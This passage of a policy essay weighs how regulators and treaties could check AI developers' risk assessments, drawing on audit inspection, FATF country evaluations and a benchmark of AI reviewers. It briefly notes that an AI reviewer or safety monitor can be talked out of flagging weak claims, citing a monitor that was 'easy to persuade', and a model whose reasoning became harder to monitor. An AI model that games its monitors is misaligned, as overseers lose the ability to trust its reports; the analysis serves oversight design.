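- The PCAOB's budget for 2025 was about $400 million. It reviews parts of roughly 800 audits a year, which comes to about $500,000 per audit. The true cost of an inspection is lower, perhaps half of that, because the budget also pays for writing standards and for enforcement.

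These rough figures suggest that finding enough qualified reviewers is harder than paying them. Twenty-nine qualified reviewers would be most of METR's staff. Demand for reviewers is also rising because Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

One way to use fewer reviewers is to review each company at regular intervals instead of reviewing each new model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this much more promising for misalignment risk, and it also covers models that a company uses only internally. But the interval can't be too long. If Anthropic's models are improving at twice the old rate, an 11-week review now spans as much progress as a 22-week review would have before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would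 stop the acceleration over the next year.

### When skimping pays

A regulator that can't review everything can inspect some assessments and hope that the threat improves the rest. Let S be what a developer saves by doing a poor assessment, q the chance that the regulator inspects it, d the chance that the inspection detects the poor work, and F the penalty. A developer that cares only about money gains by skimping if

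S > q × d × F

If S is $5 million, q is 10 percent and d is 60 percent, the penalty has to exceed 5 / (0.1 × 0.6), or about $83 million, before careful work becomes the cheaper choice. The maximum penalties in the three AI laws give very different results:

| Law | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty if q is 10% | Expected penalty if q is 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | $1 million | $60,000 | $600,000 |
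| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | $180,000 | $1.8 million |
| EU, turnover up to €500 million | €15 million | €900,000 | €9 million |
| EU, turnover of €20 billion | €600 million | €36 million | €360 million |

On these numbers, the American fines wouldn't deter a developer from saving $5 million even if inspection were certain, unless the state could count several violations. A developer that honestly follows a weak framework may face no penalty under either state's law. With a 10 percent chance of inspection, the EU's maximum fine would deter only companies with a turnover above about €2.8 billion.

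But regulators seldom impose the maximum. The PCAOB's 2025 penalties, as Bloomberg Law reported them, averaged about $480,000 per disciplinary action. If the AI Office fined the company in the last row a tenth of the maximum, F would be €60 million, which is too little.

The saving may also be far larger than $5 million, which might cover only staff and computing. If skimping brings a launch forward by two weeks, and each week is worth $20 million to the developer, S rises to $45 million and F has to exceed $750 million, which is more than any fine in the table. Taking away the gain from rushing would probably help more, for example by letting the regulator hold back a release until the developer has done the missing work.

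The quality of the inspection matters as much as its frequency. Inspectors who work from a checklist might detect poor work only 5 percent of the time. With q still at 10 percent, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to deter poor work. Inspecting every developer this way would deter them less than inspecting one in ten properly, because the combined chance of detection would be 5 percent instead of 6.

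Being caught can damage a developer's reputation as well as lead to a fine. If R is the cost of that damage, the developer compares S with q × d × (F + R). A company with $5 billion in annual sales would lose $100 million in sales if a damning report drove away 2 percent of its business for a year. Arthur Andersen lost nearly all of its business. But R is zero if the report stays confidential, and it may be small if customers care more about how well a model writes code than about its risk assessment. It's unclear whether METR's critical review in May cost Anthropic any sales.

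The formula assumes that developers skimp on purpose. Larkfield scored refusals as wrong answers, but not to save money, and it might have done so whatever the penalty. A fine can't deter a mistake that the developer doesn't know it is making, but an inspector can find and explain it. This is a good reason to inspect every developer regularly, and there are few enough to make that feasible. Inspecting all of them also cuts the penalty needed in the first example from $83 million to about $8 million, less than the maximum that even a small company faces in the EU.

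The PCAOB can leave most audits uninspected because one bad audit seldom does great damage outside the company and its investors. A bad assessment of a dangerous model could do much more damage. So it seems better for an AI regulator to visit every developer and save effort by checking only a sample of each one's claims. If a risk report rests on eight main claims, inspectors could pick three at random after the developer submits it and trace them back to the raw data. If two of the eight are badly supported, the chance of picking at least one of them is 64 percent. The developer has to prepare all eight properly because it doesn't know which three inspectors will choose.

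### Random checks or informed ones

Random selection is hard to predict, but it doesn't use what inspectors already know. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, measured the value of that knowledge in a second Gujarat experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator on a sample of 960 plants. The regulator's staff normally decided which plants to visit, and many plants got fewer visits than the rules prescribed. The researchers chose about half of the plants at random, and the regulator raised inspections there to at least the prescribed minimum.

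Inspectors visited the chosen plants more than twice as often as the others and cited them for violations more often, but average pollution did not fall significantly. The extra visits mostly turned up plants that were moderately over the limit. The regulator kept its costly penalties for extreme polluters, and it was no better at finding those than before. The experiment raised q in the formula, but F was close to zero for most of the plants affected.

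The researchers then used a statistical model of how the regulator and the plants respond to each other. They estimated that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the weak effect of the extra visits comes directly from the experiment.

Gujarat's inspectors knew which industries were dirty and had readings from earlier visits, whereas AI regulators are only starting to collect such information. Even informed targeting doesn't always work, as the PCAOB's uneven record of picking out bad audits in advance suggests. An AI regulator would have to keep some random checks to learn whether its suspicions are accurate. It might examine three random claims from every risk report, along with any that look doubtful, and compare how often the claims in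 each group are unsupported.

### Can AI do the reviewing?

AI already does some of the work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used most of its free tokens from Anthropic for data analysis. But this speeds up only part of a review. If data analysis takes 60 percent of a review and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole review still takes 46 percent as long as before, because the interviews and arguments are no faster. Anthropic's staff may have noticed something similar. Brinsa reports that in informal polls they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast.

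To save more than that, AI would have to judge quality itself. Baig, Joren and Benton tested something close to this in *TASTE* (August 2026). They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, the same researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other and was strongly confident about both. An AI model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

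The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher on 60 percent of the pairs. Other researchers would agree on an estimated 77 percent. Random guessing would average 50 percent, but with only 92 pairs it would often score anywhere from 40 to 60, as nearly all the other models did. Fable 5's score rose as it reasoned for longer, from 48 percent at its lowest setting to 60 at its highest.

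Baig and colleagues also found two biases that would be serious faults in a reviewer. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. An AI reviewer with this second bias might pass a risk report just because it addresses every heading in the Code of Practice.

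Doing well at other tasks doesn't seem to be enough to make a model a good reviewer. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance on TASTE, though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The human results are also worrying. Before the discussions, researchers of all confidence levels agreed on only 53 percent of pairs, so one expert's opinion of a proposal barely predicted another's. Agreement rose to 68 percent among strongly confident researchers who had discussed the proposals, and it reached 77 percent only when Baig and colleagues also limited the comparison to pairs with a clear gap in the scores. The scoring and discussion took about 40 minutes of researchers' time per proposal. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked, so these figures don't show whether the researchers were right. Regulators who want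 consistent judgements of quality should probably budget for at least two reviewers and time for them to argue.

Judging proposals is probably harder for AI than judging risk reports, because a proposal describes research that nobody has done yet, while a risk report makes many claims that a reviewer can check against records, such as how many questions the model refused or which version the team tested. An AI reviewer with access to Larkfield's logs could count the 108 refusals in seconds. TASTE is more relevant to questions that depend on judgement, such as whether a threat model leaves out the worst risk. Models also don't yet do whole jobs reliably. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

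For now, the most promising arrangement is for an AI to flag suspect claims and for people to check them. Suppose Larkfield's next risk report contains 300 checkable claims, 10 of them wrong. An AI reviewer flags eight of the wrong claims and, by mistake, 29 of the 290 correct ones. At half an hour per claim, a person can check the 37 flagged claims in about 19 hours, instead of 150 hours for all 300. This review would still miss the two errors that the AI didn't flag and anything Larkfield left out of the report, such as a test run.

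A regulator could measure these rates cheaply by planting errors in old reports, because an AI reviewer can read hundreds of altered copies without getting tired or suspicious. The regulator should keep some kinds of planted error secret. If Larkfield can run the same AI reviewer on its own drafts, it will correct some real mistakes, but it can also reword a weak argument until the reviewer stops flagging it. The reviewer may be easy to persuade, as Anthropic's monitor was in the Mythos 5 incident. The regulator also shouldn't rely only on a model from the company under review, because that model might miss the same errors as the people and models that wrote the report. Using two models from different developers would cost a little more, and a person could start with the claims on which the models disagree.

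## Can international rules rest on judgements of quality, or should they demand something else?

A national regulator that finds a risk report inadequate can order the developer to redo it, and a court can settle any dispute. Countries that sign a treaty often have no regulator or court with these powers over them. Suppose a treaty obliges each country to make its AI developers assess their models before release. If Larkfield released its model with no report, its government would plainly have failed to enforce the treaty. But Larkfield has a report, and a rival country objects that it scored 108 refusals as wrong answers. Larkfield's government replies that this is a normal way to score a test, and that the rival only wants to slow a successful competitor.

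Either government could be sincere. Even disinterested experts often disagree about quality, as the researchers in TASTE did, and these governments have a lot at stake. Treaty law makes this worse, because a serious breach by one country can entitle the others to suspend their own obligations. A country that wants to escape the treaty therefore has a reason to find fault with another country's reports.

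### How countries grade each other on money laundering

Governments already judge the quality of one another's work in some fields. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its 40 Recommendations, which cover matters such as checking bank customers' identities and reporting suspicious transactions. FATF and nine regional bodies check compliance through mutual evaluations, in which experts from several governments review another country.

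These evaluations used to concentrate on whether a country had the right laws. FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* explains that experience showed this wasn't enough. Since 2013 the assessors have given two separate sets of grades:

| | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What assessors grade | The 40 Recommendations | 11 outcomes, such as understanding the country's risks |
| Top grade | Compliant: no shortcomings | High: minor improvements needed |
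| Second | Largely compliant: minor shortcomings | Substantial: moderate improvements needed |
| Third | Partially compliant: moderate shortcomings | Moderate: major improvements needed |
| Bottom | Non-compliant: major shortcomings | Low: fundamental improvements needed |

Technical compliance roughly corresponds to existence and conformity. Effectiveness covers quality and goes partly beyond it, because the assessors ask whether the system works. As FinIntegrity explains, they judge how far the country achieves each outcome rather than checking specific requirements. They have to rely on indirect signs, such as prosecutions and confiscated assets, because nobody has a credible estimate of how much money criminals launder.

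An evaluation takes up to 18 months. FATF's president picks the assessors from a pool of trained experts, and the country under review has no say in the choice. The assessors spend about four months on the country's laws, choose which areas to concentrate on, and then visit. The burden of proof is on the country. It can comment on the draft and meet the assessors, and independent reviewers also read the report. But the assessors decide which grades to propose. FATF's members then discuss the report and can overrule the assessors only by consensus, and that country has no vote.

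The consensus rule protects the assessors from politics. Even a country with many allies can't get a bad grade removed if one other member objects. If members had to agree unanimously to give a bad grade, a single ally could block it.

### The gap between laws and results

In its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards*, FATF (2022) compared the two sets of grades for 120 jurisdictions. On average, 76 percent got one of the top two grades for technical compliance, up from 36 percent in 2012, but only 21 percent did so for effectiveness. On company ownership, 52 percent had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9 percent applied them effectively.

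The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. FATF raised countries' technical grades when they fixed their laws, but took all the effectiveness grades from the original evaluations. On the Recommendation about assessing risk, these updates raised the share of countries with one of the top two grades from just over 50 percent to 75 percent. But even if the average for all 40 Recommendations had also started at about 50 percent, it would still have been far above 21 percent.

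FATF's rules also require every country to assess its own money-laundering risks, a duty much like the one in AI law. In a sample of 59 countries, more than 90 percent had done so by the time the assessors visited. But nearly two thirds had finished within the previous year, about a third of those within the previous six months. For over half the countries, it was their first risk assessment. Many had no time to act on the findings. FATF complains that many countries still take a "tick box" approach to new laws.

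Nearly all of these countries would have passed under a treaty that required only that a risk assessment exist. But even that basic duty had some effect, because the approaching inspection led many of them to do an assessment for the first time.

### What a bad grade can cost

In the fourth round of evaluations, which began in 2013, a country could face a special review if it got "moderate" or "low" on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, including at least two "lows". Poor technical grades could also lead to a review, which could end in a public warning about the country. By 2022 FATF had publicly identified more than 80 jurisdictions in this way, and over 60 had made the required changes and been removed from the list. That is good evidence that governments respond to the pressure, but it doesn't show how much money laundering fell afterwards.

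Because the grades feed into a fixed rule, a single judgement can decide whether a country qualifies for special review. Suppose a country is graded "substantial" on two outcomes, "moderate" on seven and "low" on two. It qualifies. If the assessors had graded one of the "low" outcomes as "moderate", it would not have qualified, provided its technical grades were good enough. Under the official guidance, "moderate" means the country achieves the outcome "to some extent" and "low" means it does so "to a negligible extent". Two competent teams could easily disagree about which applies.

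Critics have several doubts about whether the grades are fair and consistent:

- Mariano Federici argues that assessors often treat corruption, weak courts and political instability as background instead of as causes of poor results, according to K2 Integrity's *Mariano Federici Authors RUSI Journal Article*. Federici's examples are Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. A bank regulator there might do good work and still see its country get a bad grade because the courts are slow. But a foreign bank wants to know whether the system works, whoever is to blame.
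- RUSI's *Lessons Learned from the Fourth Round of Mutual Evaluations*, from a British think tank, examines whether practical problems during an evaluation affect its outcome. If they do, the grades partly measure how good officials are at being evaluated.
- *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments* (2024) looks for racial differences in FATF's results. It also points out that FATF's grades and lists dominate many commercial indexes of country risk, so any bias in them would carry over to the indexes.

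On understanding and responding to risk, 82 percent of FATF's own members got one of the top two effectiveness grades, compared with 19 percent of countries that belonged only to a regional body. FATF's members are mostly richer and have had more practice, but assessors may also be kinder to them, so the grades alone don't show whether the gap reflects better work. FATF could test for leniency by having two teams grade the same country independently, one of them with no assessors from the body that country belongs to.

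Despite these difficulties, FATF hasn't gone back to checking laws. For the fifth round, it shortened the cycle, gave more attention to each country's biggest risks, and concentrated follow-up on specific actions. It also revised its methodology, a common guide for assessors. FATF's *Handout 5th Round Methodology* says the IMF and World Bank use it too. Assessors who share a guide ask the same questions, but they may still grade the same answer differently.

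FATF grades countries and doesn't publish a verdict on each bank. An AI treaty could easily copy this by having assessors grade how well a government supervises its developers, using a few risk reports as evidence. A dispute over Larkfield's virology test would then be one item in a long evaluation and wouldn't by itself put Larkfield's country in breach.

### When a duty to plan is the right tool

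Larkfield's government might ask why the treaty should require risk assessments at all. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, compare three kinds of rule. A government can tell companies which technology to use, which works best when companies are alike and their technology is stable. It can set a result they must achieve, which works best when it can measure results cheaply. Or it can make them plan how to control a risk themselves, which makes most sense when neither condition holds.

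That describes advanced AI well. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend planning duties for AI. Their main reason, given in the Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), is that AI is too varied for fixed rules.

But planning duties demand a lot of the regulator. Coglianese and Lazer write that where companies have little reason of their own to do the work, the regulator must be able to evaluate the data behind a plan, judge whether the plan fits the data, and check that the company carries it out. American meat plants, for example, must write their own plans to prevent contamination. The government had inspectors in every plant, but its audit office found in 2002 that they typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plans. An AI treaty would need people who can evaluate AI companies' plans and whom rival governments trust.

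A planning duty can even discourage companies from looking for problems. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a company thinks a study has a 10 percent chance of finding a way to save $1 million, so the study is worth $100,000 to it. But if the study also has a 10 percent chance of finding an improvement that helps only the public, which the government would force the company to make at a cost of $2 million, its expected value falls to minus $100,000 and the company skips the study. Larkfield has a similar reason not to test a version of its model that doesn't refuse, because a score of 81 percent would oblige it to hold the model back. So a rule that makes developers act on their findings should also specify some of the tests they have to run.

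Companies sometimes carry out plans without being forced to. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but doesn't require them to follow the plan. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* concludes that planning duties can help but are not reliable enough to be the main way of protecting the environment. They would probably be even less reliable for AI, because using fewer chemicals often saves money, whereas following an AI risk plan may mean delaying or giving up a launch, which costs money.

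### A possible convention in 2027

Governments may soon have to decide what an AI treaty should demand. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's rules for advanced AI. These include the lack of independent verification of safety claims and the government's lack of legal power to demand access to models. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the AI Security Institute sees a new model before release, or that anyone acts when its assessment differs from the company's.

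British law can fix only part of this, because companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. The committee has therefore asked for evidence on how the UK could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency. The committee hasn't yet said what the convention should require. In September it planned to ask Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic which international requirements should be mandatory, according to UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026).

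Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that American developers have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. A foreign government would still have to decide whether to trust auditors the developers had hired.

### Keeping to facts that anyone can check

Treaty negotiators would be safest including only duties whose breach is obvious. The treaty could require a developer to file a report before release, give an outside evaluator 20 days with the model, and report a serious incident within 72 hours. Governments that distrust each other could still agree on whether these things had happened. False accusations would be harder to make, and a guilty government would find it harder to dismiss a true one as politics. This might also be the only kind of treaty that the United States and China would both sign.

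Larkfield could satisfy all of these duties with its existing assessment. FATF's figures suggest that this would be common, since countries passed laws much faster than they made them work. A treaty like this might do harm if it led people to think that a model was safe because its paperwork had arrived on time. It would still be useful as a minimum, since it would give governments a report to examine.

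### Asking for evidence instead of good work

Negotiators could go further by specifying the evidence a developer must hand over. This might include every test run, the raw answers, the number of refusals, the exact model version, and thresholds fixed before testing. An inspector could then find Larkfield's refusals within minutes. The two governments would no longer argue about what the model did, though they might still disagree about what the refusals mean.

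Some of this works even without trust. A developer could prove that it set a threshold before testing by registering a hash, a short code computed from the text of the document that states the threshold. The hash doesn't reveal the threshold, but if the developer later publishes a document with a different number, its hash won't match the registered one.

A useless test can produce complete evidence, and it's hard to write a rule that excludes useless tests. Coglianese and Lazer explain that if a rule only asks for "appropriate" steps, inspectors have to enforce it arbitrarily and companies can exploit the ambiguity. If it spells out every step, companies lose the freedom to find better methods. A treaty makes the second problem worse, because dozens of governments may have to approve a change. Negotiators could put the list of evidence in an annex that a technical committee updates each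 year.

Raw records of a virology test may also be dangerous to share, and Larkfield is unlikely to want a rival government to read them. Inspectors from a neutral body could examine the most sensitive records on Larkfield's premises.

Cotra thinks much of the talk about verification is premature, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are still too vague to check and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra argues that the field first needs far more concrete evidence about the risk and how companies manage it. Outsiders would help produce this evidence by proposing hypotheses about the risk and looking for ways to test them, instead of going through a company's safety case line by line.

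Cotra wants as much of this evidence as possible to be public, for three reasons. Companies could learn enough about competitors' methods to try them, which is now hard to do privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company staff from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

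The last reason is especially strong between countries. A Chinese scientist has no reason to take an American evaluator's word that an American model is safe, or vice versa, but either could read the data. Publication has limits, however. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but, as Cotra acknowledges, left out its prompts and code. Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence about its research speed. Governments may insist on more redactions than companies do if they think a rival country would use the details to catch up.

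The science could also take years to mature, and Cotra writes that many in the industry think the danger is already urgent. In the meantime, a treaty could require developers to produce and publish certain evidence, and anyone could check whether they had. Negotiators could add standards for judging that evidence once scientists know enough to write them.

### A list of judgement calls

Evidence still doesn't show every choice that went into it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life cycle where developers have to make judgement calls that better science can't settle. Developers would say what they decided at each point and why, but the Office wouldn't tell them what to decide.

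One of Martino Lena's examples is the opposite of Larkfield's scoring rule. In some tests of GPT-6 Astra's abilities, OpenAI counted a refusal as a success, assuming the model could help but was unwilling. That may overstate the model's abilities. OpenAI partly disclosed this choice, but its report didn't present it as a choice about which error to prefer. In another example, OpenAI released the model although its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and relied mainly on the model's good behaviour. In the third, Anthropic didn't give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, then committed to embedded evaluators a few days later.

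With a common list, the Office could compare developers and notice which ones regularly make unusual choices. Suppose nine developers either count refusals as successes or test a version that doesn't refuse, while Larkfield counts refusals as failures. An official could ask Larkfield why without first proving that its work is bad. If governments disagreed about the quality of that work, part of their dispute would become the simpler question of whether Larkfield declared its choice.

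But Larkfield could declare the choice, give a bland reason and carry on. The Office would also struggle to anticipate choices such as Larkfield's decision to test knowledge of laboratory mistakes instead of planning. And if most developers make the same bad choice, a careful developer will look like the outlier. Reviewers would know from the list where to look, but somebody would still have to judge the answers.

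### Letting a panel judge

The parties to a treaty could give a standing panel of experts the job of judging the quality of assessments, publish its reasons and allow an appeal. Well over a hundred governments already put up with critical grades from outsiders under FATF, whose rules for choosing assessors would be a good model. A panel can also examine whether an assessment's evidence supports its conclusion, which checkable duties don't test.

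How the panel votes would matter. Suppose five experts each judge a report correctly 70 percent of the time, independently of one another:

| Votes needed to call a report inadequate | Sound reports wrongly condemned | Inadequate reports caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 53% |

Requiring four votes makes false accusations rare but lets nearly half of the bad reports through. The right choice depends on what happens next. If the panel's verdict could lead to sanctions, governments would probably insist on four votes. If it only led to a second assessment or a closer inspection, three would be enough, because a mistake would cost the developer some time and little else. (Experts who trained at the same few organisations will tend to make the same mistakes, so real panels would do worse than the table suggests.)

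Appeals can correct some errors, but they also give governments another way to obstruct the process. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A country that loses a case can still appeal, which leaves the dispute unresolved. A treaty could avoid this by keeping members in office until their replacements arrive and by letting the panel's finding stand during an appeal.

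The hardest problem is that only two countries have most of the leading AI developers, whereas FATF can draw assessors from many countries with comparable banking systems. The experts who know the most about American models usually work in the United States, and the other large group of experts works for its main rival. Experts from elsewhere would be more neutral but would need extensive access, probably at least the second of the four AI Assurance Levels. A bad grade is also a weaker threat to a superpower. A small country on FATF's list may worry that foreign banks will avoid it, but few customers would give up the best AI model because a panel had criticised the developer's home government.

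### Limits on the models

Another answer is to stop judging assessments and limit what developers may build or release. A thorough report doesn't make a dangerous model safe. A limit also takes the decision about acceptable risk away from the company. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a government that answers to Parliament to make that decision, and the first of the ten gaps it identifies is that Britain hasn't defined which harms and risks are acceptable. Without that definition, even a perfect panel couldn't judge whether Larkfield was right to call its risk acceptable.

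Limits on physical things, such as the number of chips in a data centre or the computing power used to train a model, are the easiest to check. But these measures are only a rough guide to danger, and limits based on them go out of date. Suppose that each year, better methods let developers train an equally capable model with a third of the computing power needed the year before. After two years, a cap of 10^26 operations would allow a model that would have needed 9 × 10^26 when the treaty began. Negotiators could lower the cap each year, but they would be guessing how fast the methods were improving.

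Limits on ability track the danger more closely but are harder to enforce. If a treaty banned any model that scored above 65 percent on a virology test, Larkfield would report 52 percent and its rival would calculate 81 percent. They would again argue about refusals and about whether Larkfield had tried hard enough to draw out the model's full ability. A limit on ability therefore still depends on the quality of the test, but at least the parties know in advance which result matters.

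Governments can use more than one kind of rule. American meat plants have to follow their own safety plans, and the government has also set limits on E. coli and Salmonella. Coglianese and Lazer note that officials thought the limits weren't enough by themselves, because inspectors can test only a few samples and some meat has to leave the plant before the results come back. Similarly, AI inspectors can try only a tiny share of the ways people might use a model, and developers often release models before anyone has finished studying them.
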